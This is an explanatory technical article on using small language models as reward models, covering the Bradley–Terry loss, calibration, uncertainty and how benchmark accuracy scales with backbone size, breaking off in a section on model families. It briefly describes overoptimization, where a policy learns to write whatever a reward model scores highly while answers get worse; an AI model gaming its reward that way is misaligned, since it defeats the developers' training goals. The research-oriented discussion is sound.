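# Small language models as reward models: how size affects accuracy, calibration and uncertainty estimates

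## What a reward model does, and why its size and calibration matter

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for a better response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who are slow and must be paid for every answer they read. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model, the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards. During that training, all feedback comes from the reward model rather than directly from people, so errors in the reward model pass into the policy.

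Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. A small backbone, with 8 billion (8B) parameters or fewer, costs far less to run than a large one. Whether it is good enough depends on how often it picks the better response and whether its probabilities match people's choices.

### From a preference pair to a reward

The training data consists of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" One response explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and the other claims that the sky reflects the sea. The annotator, who may be a person or another language model instructed to judge, picks the first. The data records only that choice, with no score for either response.

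A language model does not output rewards as it comes. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers, an embedding, and its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard conversion. The developer removes the last layer, takes the embedding of the final token of the prompt and response, and attaches a new layer, the scalar head, that maps this embedding to one number:

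r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the final-token embedding, and w and b the weights of the head. The final token suits models such as Llama and Qwen, which process text from left to right, because only its embedding can draw on the whole response. For encoders, an older type of language model that processes text in both directions, developers usually take the embedding of a special classification token instead.

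The head is a tiny part of a reward model. *HARVE* (2026), a study of how to make reward models harder to exploit by editing their heads, lists an embedding width of 1,024 for a 0.6B reward model and 4,096 for several 7B or 8B models. A linear head therefore has about a thousand parameters in the 0.6B model and four thousand in the larger ones, so nearly all of the difference between small and large reward models is in the backbone.

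Most recipes train the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026), which concerns culturally appropriate answers, started from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with a randomly initialized head and updated every weight for two passes over the data, with a learning rate twice as high for the smaller model. *OR Else* (2026) instead froze a Llama-3.2-1B backbone, compressed it to 4 bits per weight, and trained only a two-layer head of about a million parameters on 8,000 pairs. Freezing the backbone saves memory and time, but the head can then use only the information already in the embedding.

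### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Training needs a rule that connects two rewards to one label. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half. The difference inside the brackets is called the margin. If the scattering answer gets a reward of 1.5 and the sea answer 0.5, the margin is 1 and the probability is σ(1) = 0.73. The reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose the scattering answer.

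The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual label, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. For the sky pair, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the sea answer, it would be 1.31. Equal rewards give a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and training starts near this value if the head's initial weights are small and random. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

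The loss also determines how much each pair affects the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) derives a pair's weight as one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. The sky pair has a weight of 0.27. With the label reversed, its weight would be 0.73, and a pair that the model already ranks correctly with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.01. Because the weight never reaches zero, training keeps widening the margin even on correctly ordered pairs, and the formula for a single pair sets no limit on that margin.

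The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Because it gives each response a single score, it also cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why a lone reward means nothing

If we add 100 to both rewards in the example, the scattering answer has 101.5 and the sea answer 100.5. The margin is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state in *Poolwise* that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison between responses to that prompt unchanged. Training on pairs therefore doesn't constrain the constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next.

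So a reward of 1.5 is not itself a probability. Applying σ gives 0.82, but this is only the predicted chance that the response beats another response to the same prompt with a reward of exactly zero. Rewards also can't be compared across prompts, so an answer to a chemistry question with a reward of 1.5 is not necessarily better than a requested poem with a reward of 0.9.

Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the probability. Doubling both gives 3.0 and 1.0, a margin of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The responses are still ranked in the same order, but the prediction is considerably more confident.

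### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where the model gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response about 73% of the time.

A reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated but inaccurate. For example, two reward models might rank 100 pairs of responses identically and agree with the annotators on 80 of them, an accuracy of 80%. If the first always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.55 and the second always gives it 0.99, the first is underconfident by 25 percentage points and the second overconfident by 19. A benchmark that counts correct rankings would give them the same score. They could even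 be the same model with its rewards on different scales, since 0.55 corresponds to a reward margin of 0.20 and 0.99 to a margin of 4.60, about 23 times as large.

The log loss does differ between the two models, averaging 0.64 for the first and 0.93 for the second. A model that gives 0.80 throughout would average 0.50, and one that always gives 0.50 would average 0.69. The overconfident second model does worse than both, despite being right four times out of five, because each of its 20 mistakes has a loss of 4.6. The expected calibration error measures calibration alone, by averaging the gaps between probability and frequency.

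Good calibration on its own is worth little. A model that answers 0.5 to every pair has perfect calibration and no use.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict a probability near one half for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the labels themselves. Suppose ten annotators compare two haiku about autumn and split five to five, and a thousand more would also split evenly. Then 0.5 is the right prediction.

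Suppose a reward model trained on English small talk has to compare two answers about Icelandic tax law. Tax lawyers in Reykjavik might agree on which is correct. The model's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge and would shrink with more data of the right kind. The model may still produce a probability far from one half, because the margin can be large and arbitrary on unfamiliar text. Since this uncertainty can't be detected from the single probability, researchers add a separate estimate, for instance from the disagreement within an ensemble of several models or heads.

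The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness is in the annotator's choice. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Other researchers let the reward vary too, with a noise level for each response, and more noise moves the preference probability closer to one half. Uncertainty figures from the two kinds of model are therefore not interchangeable.

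### What each use needs from the scores

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it needs only their order. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. The usual objective is the reward minus a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original policy. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore has no effect, but multiplying the rewards changes the policy. With λ = 1 and two responses that started out equally likely, rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 make the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other, and doubling the rewards raises this to 7.4 times. An overconfident reward model thus pushes the policy harder than the evidence justifies, which matters for overoptimization,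 where the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which removes the overall scale but keeps the relative gaps. Choosing which pairs of responses to send to annotators requires probabilities and, ideally, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because labels are wasted on pairs where people disagree.

Filtering a dataset, for example by keeping the best 30% of responses across thousands of prompts, requires comparing rewards between prompts. These comparisons are affected by the constant that pairwise training leaves free, since it can differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested two ways of training Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B and 1.7B, using human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned only the rating differences within each prompt, while the other also learned to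 match its average reward for a prompt to the average rating there. The differences-only version had slightly higher pairwise accuracy at both sizes (76.1% against 75.3% at 1.7B) but was worse at filtering, as the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average at 1.7B and 0.10 lower at 0.6B. These effects are small, but they had the same sign in all five training runs at each size.

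### The cost argument for small backbones

A forward pass, one run of a text through the network, takes about two operations per parameter per token, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A 0.6B model needs about 1.2 billion operations per token and an 8B model about 16 billion, roughly 13 times as many. At two bytes per parameter, the small model's weights take up 1.2 gigabytes of memory and the large model's take up 16. These operation counts leave out the part of the attention mechanism whose computation grows with the length of the text. The small model also rarely runs a full 13 times faster, because a small model often leaves a large chip partly idle.

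How much compute a smaller reward model saves depends on the size of the policy. If an 8B policy writes the responses, scoring them with an 8B reward model roughly doubles the arithmetic per response token, while a 0.6B reward model adds about 7.5%. With a 70B policy, even the 8B reward model adds only about 11%, so a smaller one saves a much smaller share of the total. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) also distinguishes between temporary and ongoing use. In RLHF, a large reward model uses compute only until training ends, but in data filtering, or when a deployed system scores several candidate answers for every user request, it uses compute for as long as the system runs.

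Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limited *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a widely used series of open reward models, to backbones of at most 8B parameters, citing training cost and practicality of deployment, though they acknowledged that 70B backbones give greater gains. They used a typical set of backbones: Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B, Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B.

Below 0.5B parameters, the usual candidates are encoders such as DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT. Pan used ModernBERT at 150 and 400 million parameters, but instead of using a scalar head, the model takes both responses as input and fills in a missing word that identifies the better one. It therefore can't score a single response on its own, and finding the best of 16 takes at least 15 comparisons.

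Newer backbones arrived during 2026. In early March, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for four small Qwen3.5 models. The smallest has 0.8B parameters, and Qwen gives its embedding width as 1,024 and its vocabulary as 248,320 tokens. Its embedding table therefore holds about 254 million parameters, nearly a third of the model. Looking up embeddings requires almost no arithmetic, so the two-operations rule overstates the computation the model needs. The largest, at 9B, is just over the limit for a small model, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has already trained it as a reward model with a scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss. In September the Chinese company ModelBest released MiniCPM5-2B, which ranked first among open models under 4B on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026).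 That ranking measures general ability, so a high-scoring backbone still needs to be tested on preference pairs.

*ModernELECTRA* (2026) presents new compact encoders and explains its focus on small sizes with figures from Ettin, a suite of encoders all trained on the same data. Each doubling between 17 and 68 million parameters added about four points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters added 0.8 points.

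## How accuracy changes with parameter count

Larger backbones give more accurate reward models, but between 0.6B and 8B later doublings usually add less than earlier ones. The clearest evidence is the Skywork-Reward-V2 series from 2025. Liu and colleagues trained its seven main models on the same 26 million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so models in the same backbone family differ in little except size. They scored each model on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with known answers.

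| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
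| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

PPE Preference contains 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. PPE Correctness contains right and wrong answers to questions from existing tests of math, code, knowledge and instruction following. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task. GPT-4 produced its labels, and people then checked them. The other four benchmarks are more informative about the effect of size.

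### The gain per doubling

The Qwen3 average rises by 8.4 points between 0.6B and 8B. Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, it is fairer to compare the gains per doubling of parameter count. The 4.3-point gain from 0.6B to 1.7B covers log₂(1.7/0.6) ≈ 1.5 doublings, which is 2.9 points per doubling. The rate falls to 2.1 between 1.7B and 4B, and to 1.5 between 4B and 8B.

Each doubling of parameter count removes about 10% of the remaining errors between 0.6B and 1.7B, 9% between 1.7B and 4B, and 7% between 4B and 8B. Because this share shrinks, the slowdown in accuracy gains can't be explained only by larger models having fewer errors left to remove.

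The Llama models depart from this pattern, gaining 3.0 points per doubling from 1B to 3B and 6.1 from 3B to 8B. The 1B and 3B backbones belong to Llama 3.2 and the 8B backbone to Llama 3.1, so the 3B and 8B models differ in more than parameter count. At 8B, Llama is 6.5 points ahead of Qwen3, which is more than Qwen3 gains between 1.7B and 8B.

### Why the older RewardBench hides differences

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first standard benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It measures accuracy on these pairs, so guessing scores 50%. The final score is a weighted average over sections, in which a section of older test sets gets half weight.

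The Qwen3 4B and 8B models are 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, or about nine pairs if every pair counts equally, and 2.7 points apart on RewardBench 2. One reason the gap is smaller on RewardBench is that the 8B model already scores 93.7% there, which leaves little room for improvement.

Small models may also benefit from how many benchmarks build their response pairs. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) points out that the better response often comes from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognizing the strong model's style, without checking the content.

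High RewardBench scores are also a poor guide to performance on other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 did not reliably do better elsewhere than those scoring about 80. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the ranking was less varied than it appeared.

### RewardBench 2, category by category

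*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest reward, so random guessing scores 25%.

The four-way format, which has one correct response and three wrong ones, widens the score gaps between good models. If a reward model ranks the correct response above each wrong one with probability p, independently, it picks the correct response with probability p³. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 then raises the four-way score from 73% to 86%. Real errors are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice but in the same direction.

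The Qwen3 models in the Skywork series scored as follows.

| Category (prompts) | What is wrong with the rejected responses | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | False statements, often subtle | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 21.6 |
| Precise instruction following (160) | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 9.1 |
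| Math (183) | Wrong solutions to school or college problems | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| Safety (450) | They comply with a request that the model should refuse | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 9.6 |
| Focus (495) | They miss the point or answer a different question | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| Ties (102) | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 38.9 |

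The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories. The Ties category therefore accounts for 38% of the improvement from 0.6B to 8B, although it has only 5% of the prompts. Without it, the average would rise by 12.5 points instead of 16.9.

Factuality has the next largest gain. In one example about the rules of cricket, a rejected response includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. The sentence is fluent and on topic, so detecting the error requires knowledge of cricket. Larger language models generally store more facts, which probably explains much of this gain. Focus requires less knowledge, and the 4B model does as well on it as the 8B model.

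The small gain in Math for Qwen3 amounts to 10 more correct choices out of 183, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain is small because the smallest Qwen3 model is already good at math. Size can still affect how well a model judges math, as the Llama models rise from 59.6 at 1B to 77.6 at 8B.

On this harder benchmark, the gain from each doubling of parameter count rises and then falls. The overall score improves by 4.7 points per doubling between 0.6B and 1.7B, 5.8 between 1.7B and 4B, and 2.7 between 4B and 8B. Factuality and Ties both improve fastest between 1.7B and 4B. For someone choosing among these Qwen3 models, moving from 1.7B to 4B raises the overall score more than moving from 4B to 8B.

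### Why Ties may depend most on size

A typical Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must have a higher reward than every wrong answer, and the gap between the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one must exceed the spread of rewards among the right answers.

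Suppose a reward model gives three right answers, red, green and indigo, scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and gives a wrong answer, brown, 0.9. The model meets both conditions because it ranks every right answer above the wrong one, and the gap between indigo and brown (0.6) is larger than the spread from red to indigo (0.5). If indigo drops to 1.2, the ranking is still correct, but the model fails the margin condition because the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the spread grows to 0.8.

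Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not improve a model's Ties score, since the gap and the spread change by the same factor. An overconfident model and an underconfident one can therefore have the same score, so Ties doesn't measure calibration.

One plausible reason small models do so badly here is the number of comparisons. Seven right answers and five wrong ones form 35 pairs, and a single misplaced answer makes the whole ranking wrong. If each pair were ordered correctly with probability 0.98, independently, all 35 would be correct only 49% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy on each pair therefore produces a large improvement in the score.

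The other reason is the training data. Bradley–Terry training teaches a model to score a preferred response above a rejected one, and most datasets contain few pairs that would teach it to score two right answers equally. Whether it does so then depends on whether the backbone already represents "red" and "indigo" as equally good answers to the question. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

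A comparison by Malik and colleagues supports the link with size. They trained reward models on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct with the same data. The larger model's average score was only 3.3 points higher (76.1 versus 72.8), but its Ties score was 11.9 points higher, the largest gain in any category. With a second pair of backbones, from the Tulu 3 family, the average rose by 4.0 points and Ties by 22.5. Focus fell in both comparisons, by 4.2 and 11.1 points. The researchers tried more training settings at 8B than at 70B, so these results may understate what the larger backbones can do.

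However, a Qwen2.5 7B model in the same study scored 87.6 on Ties, almost level with the Llama 70B model's 88.3, when trained on two data sources combined. When trained on either source alone, it scored 62.4 or 56.0.

A second series of models, all trained on the same data, shows how much a small dataset can exaggerate the effect of size. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trained Qwen3 reward models from 0.6B to 32B on 90% of an 80,000-pair dataset and tested them on the rest. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy rose gently with size, from 83.9% at 0.6B to 86.5% at 1.7B, 90.3% at both 4B and 8B, 93.2% at 14B and 93.5% at 32B.

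On RewardBench 2, the same models' overall scores rose with size, from 22.4 at 0.6B to 28.7 at 1.7B, 47.4 at 8B, 72.2 at 14B and 73.4 at 32B. Scores in the Ties category rose from 5.5 at 0.6B to 20.9 at 8B, then jumped to 81.5 at 14B. The 0.6B model ranked 84% of held-out pairs from its training source correctly, yet its overall RewardBench 2 score was below the 25% expected from guessing in the main categories. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a small reward model handles new kinds of prompt.

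The jump between 8B and 14B is not a general threshold. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the same data and loss scored 67.3 overall and 69.0 on Ties. The Skywork 0.6B model, trained on hundreds of times as many pairs, scored 61.3 overall.

### Style against substance: RM-Bench

RM-Bench measures whether a reward model can detect a factual error in an attractively worded answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One 8B reward model gave the correct explanation a reward of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same explanation with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation.

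The benchmark has 1,327 such items in chat, code, math and safety. Each correct and each wrong response comes in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per item. In the Easy comparisons the correct response has the richer style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong response has the richer style. The official score averages the four subject areas with equal weight (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

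Guessing gives 50% at every level, but a reward model can plausibly score lower. A model that always gave the higher score to the longer, more heavily formatted response would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. In 2025 Liu and colleagues measured 42.1% on Hard for a 27B reward model from the previous Skywork generation, so style outweighed substance in most comparisons.

Among the Qwen3 models in the new series, Easy accuracy rises only from 90.3% at 0.6B to 91.9% at 8B, while Normal accuracy rises from 78.0% to 85.7%. Hard accuracy is 54.8% at 0.6B, 59.7% at 1.7B, 67.9% at 4B and 70.1% at 8B, and it again improves fastest per doubling of size between 1.7B and 4B. A larger backbone mainly helps when the worse response has the more appealing style, which is likely once a policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

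### JudgeBench and sampling noise

JudgeBench (Tan et al., 2024) pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3 accuracy on this benchmark rises from 67.6% at 0.6B parameters to 72.9% at 1.7B, falls to 69.5% at 4B, then rises to 73.4% at 8B.

The dip at 4B is probably noise. The published percentages fit a test of 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. Between 1.7B and 4B, the number of correct choices falls by five in reasoning, two in math and two in coding, and doesn't change in knowledge. The average weights the four categories equally, so those nine choices lower it by 3.4 points. Each model's average has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points.

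By the same calculation, the apparent gain of 5.8 points from 0.6B to 8B is only about one and a half standard errors, if we treat the two scores as independent. The Llama models improve more clearly, from 65.0 at 1B to 69.2 at 3B and 80.0 at 8B, though the step from 3B to 8B involves the same change of backbone generation.

### Does size help with every kind of preference?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) studied model size and training data together. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. During training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

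Adversarial tests contain responses that look good but have a planted error or miss the question. The loss on these tests fell as a power law with more training data at all three model sizes. Objective tests have verifiable answers in areas such as coding, math and science. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of these, while the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all of them.

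Subjective tests use the opinions of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. More training data did not lower the loss on these tests for any model. The 7B and 72B models were nearly indistinguishable, but the 1.5B model differed clearly from both.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this lack of a trend to style, meaning length and formatting. As model size and training data increased, the models' predictions depended less on style, but style still counted in a response's favor in some of the human and GPT-4 labels. After a statistical correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Additional training data still did not help after the correction, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

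The Skywork results agree with WorldPM's on adversarial tests. Between Qwen3 0.6B and 8B, accuracy rises by 15.3 points on RM-Bench Hard and by 17.0 points on Focus, whose construction follows that of one of WorldPM's adversarial test sets.

The two studies seem to conflict on objective tests. Skywork's Qwen3 0.6B model scores 68.3 on PPE Correctness, which draws on the same sources as most of WorldPM's objective tests. That is well above guessing, so a small backbone can evidently learn to recognize correct answers. The difference is likely due in part to training data. WorldPM used StackExchange forum votes, which provide only very indirect training in solving science problems. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork's models on pairs from more than 40 sources, which they checked and filtered. The Qwen3 backbones are also newer than Qwen2.5.

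WorldPM tracks loss, while the Skywork study tracks accuracy. Overconfidence can raise the loss without changing the rankings, so a rising loss at 7B does not prove that the model ranked more pairs incorrectly.

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary 7B and 72B reward models on about 800,000 preference pairs, without the forum data. The 72B model, with about ten times as many parameters, was more accurate by an average of 5.7 points on eight objective tests, 3.6 on three adversarial tests and 1.0 on three subjective tests.

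Skywork's small models predict subjective preferences better as size increases, with PPE Preference scores rising from 65.3 at 0.6B to 70.6 at 8B, or about 1.4 points per doubling. In the 800,000-pair comparison, accuracy on the same kind of Chatbot Arena votes rises from 66.2% at 7B to 68.1% at 72B, or about 0.6 points per doubling. The two studies are compatible if size improves accuracy on subjective preferences among small models but barely helps among larger ones. Disagreement among voters also limits the accuracy any model can reach.

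### A power law for the loss

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smooth curve relating model size to performance for POLAR, a way of pretraining reward models without preference labels. Such a curve would let a developer predict a large model's performance from experiments with small ones. In POLAR, the reward model takes a prompt and two responses and learns to give a higher reward when both responses come from the same language model. It is then trained briefly on human rankings to judge quality relative to a reference answer.

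Dou and colleagues trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss L to the number of parameters N:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

The fit is close, with an R² of 0.9886, but the exponent is small. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425) = 0.971, a reduction of 2.9%. Going from 50 million parameters to 1 billion reduces the loss by 12%.

The formula describes the loss on POLAR's own pretraining task, so it can't be converted directly into accuracy on human preferences. Under the formula, the loss would also approach zero as model size increased indefinitely. With human labels, disagreement among annotators sets a minimum loss, and five data points spanning a factor of 20 in model size would not reveal a minimum far below the measured losses.

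The released POLAR models, at 1.8B and 7B, show that loss can fall with little gain in accuracy. Extending the formula to those sizes predicts a 5.6% lower loss for the larger model, but the two scored about the same on preference tests and were only 1.3 points apart even on STEM questions. The 7B model was better for training policies, so the preference tests did not detect a real difference.

### Small reward models and standings in 2026

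In the overall ranking on RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026), parameter count is a weak predictor of score because the models also differ in training data and backbone. Skywork's 2025 Llama 3.1 8B model ranks first with 84.1, ahead of LMUnit, a 72B model that judges answers against written criteria (82.1), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5). Skywork's Qwen3 4B model (75.5) and Llama 3.2 3B model (74.7) both score higher than a 27B reward model (72.5).

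Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published benchmark results, listed a top RewardBench 2 accuracy of 92.1 in 2026, above the previous record of 84.1.

Small generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of using a scalar head, had reached similar accuracy by January 2026. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* lists CE-RM-4B at 76.3, just above Skywork's Qwen3 4B model. It also lists TIR-Judge-Zero at 68.3 for the 4B model and 73.4 for the 8B model. This 5.1-point gain is nearly twice that of Skywork's Qwen3 models from 4B to 8B.

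*CodeScaler* (February 2026) introduced reward models for programming in three sizes, which averaged 78.8 (1.7B), 82.9 (4B) and 84.1 (8B) on RM-Bench. The gain per doubling of parameter count falls from 3.3 points to 1.2, much as it does in the Skywork series on the same benchmark.

Scores show less sign of flattening in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026), which tested how well language models judge the use of evidence from several sources. Qwen3 models not trained for this task scored 0.383 at 4B, 0.423 at 8B and 0.523 at 32B, a gain of 0.04 for the first doubling and an average of 0.05 for each of the next two. Among models from different families, which ranged from 4B to 1.6 trillion parameters, the larger model was often not the better judge.

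## Choosing a backbone at a given size: data, model family and architecture

At a fixed size, better training data can raise accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. Liu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on the Skywork preference pairs, and it averaged 74.0 on their seven benchmarks. Another team's reward model on the same backbone averaged 65.8. This 8.2-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Skywork's Qwen3 0.6B and 8B models, although the two teams' training methods may also differ.

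### How Skywork curated its data

Liu and colleagues cut about 40 million public preference pairs down to their 26 million training pairs in three steps.

1. People label a small share of the pairs. For each pair, a language model first drafts notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs. The annotators correct these notes and pick the better response. They must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They can also ask language models for advice, but they make the final decision themselves. The results are called gold labels.
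2. Language models label pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. The team trains a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs collected so far and tests it on the gold pairs. If it ranks a gold pair wrongly, the team retrieves up to eight similar unverified pairs. If it gives the correct response a probability p above one half, the limit is 8(1 − p), rounded up, which means four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. Several strong language models then vote on each retrieved pair, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of human and machine labelling produced about 1 million pairs.
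3. Two reward models filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One is the best model from the earlier rounds, and the other learns only from human-verified pairs. A pair stays in the dataset if its original label agrees with the human-trained model and with either the best model or the language models' vote.

People then checked samples of the filter's decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the labels it reversed. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, agreement was 71% and 60%.

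### What the curation adds

Liu and colleagues tested the value of curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. A reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting dataset alone. A Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that dataset, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which has 70B parameters.

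The 290,000 figure understates the labelling effort, because the filters that selected those pairs were also trained on human labels. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in the whole project. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

The human labels account for much of the benefit. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on uncurated pairs averaged 72.2. Filtering with language models and the best reward model, without human labels, raised the average to 74.2, and filtering guided by human labels raised it to 79.0. Reversing the labels that the human-guided process marked as wrong, instead of discarding those pairs, raised it further to 83.0.

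The annotators' working method also mattered. A model that averaged 71.0 gained 0.4 points from labels by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points from labels by annotators who also had the notes, and 3.2 points from labels made using the full procedure, with search engines and other tools.

Merging public datasets did not improve on using the best one alone. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each popular public dataset separately, the best model averaged 69.4. A model trained on all of the datasets together averaged 68.9.

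For budgeting, they suggest assuming $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided machine label and $0.01 per filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 would buy, for example, a combination of 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided machine labels and 1 million filtered pairs.

Data for a single task can also partly make up for size. The 4B programming model in *CodeScaler* beat a general 8B Skywork model by 1.4 points on RM-Bench, but the Skywork model was slightly better at picking the best of eight candidate programs (41.2 against 39.8). The 8B CodeScaler model beat both on that task, with 44.2.

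### Comparing model families

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench used a Llama 3 backbone. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) tested whether other backbones would do better. It compared reward models built on 40 chat models with 0.5B to 10.3B parameters. All were trained on HelpSteer2, a small set of human judgments, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each backbone.

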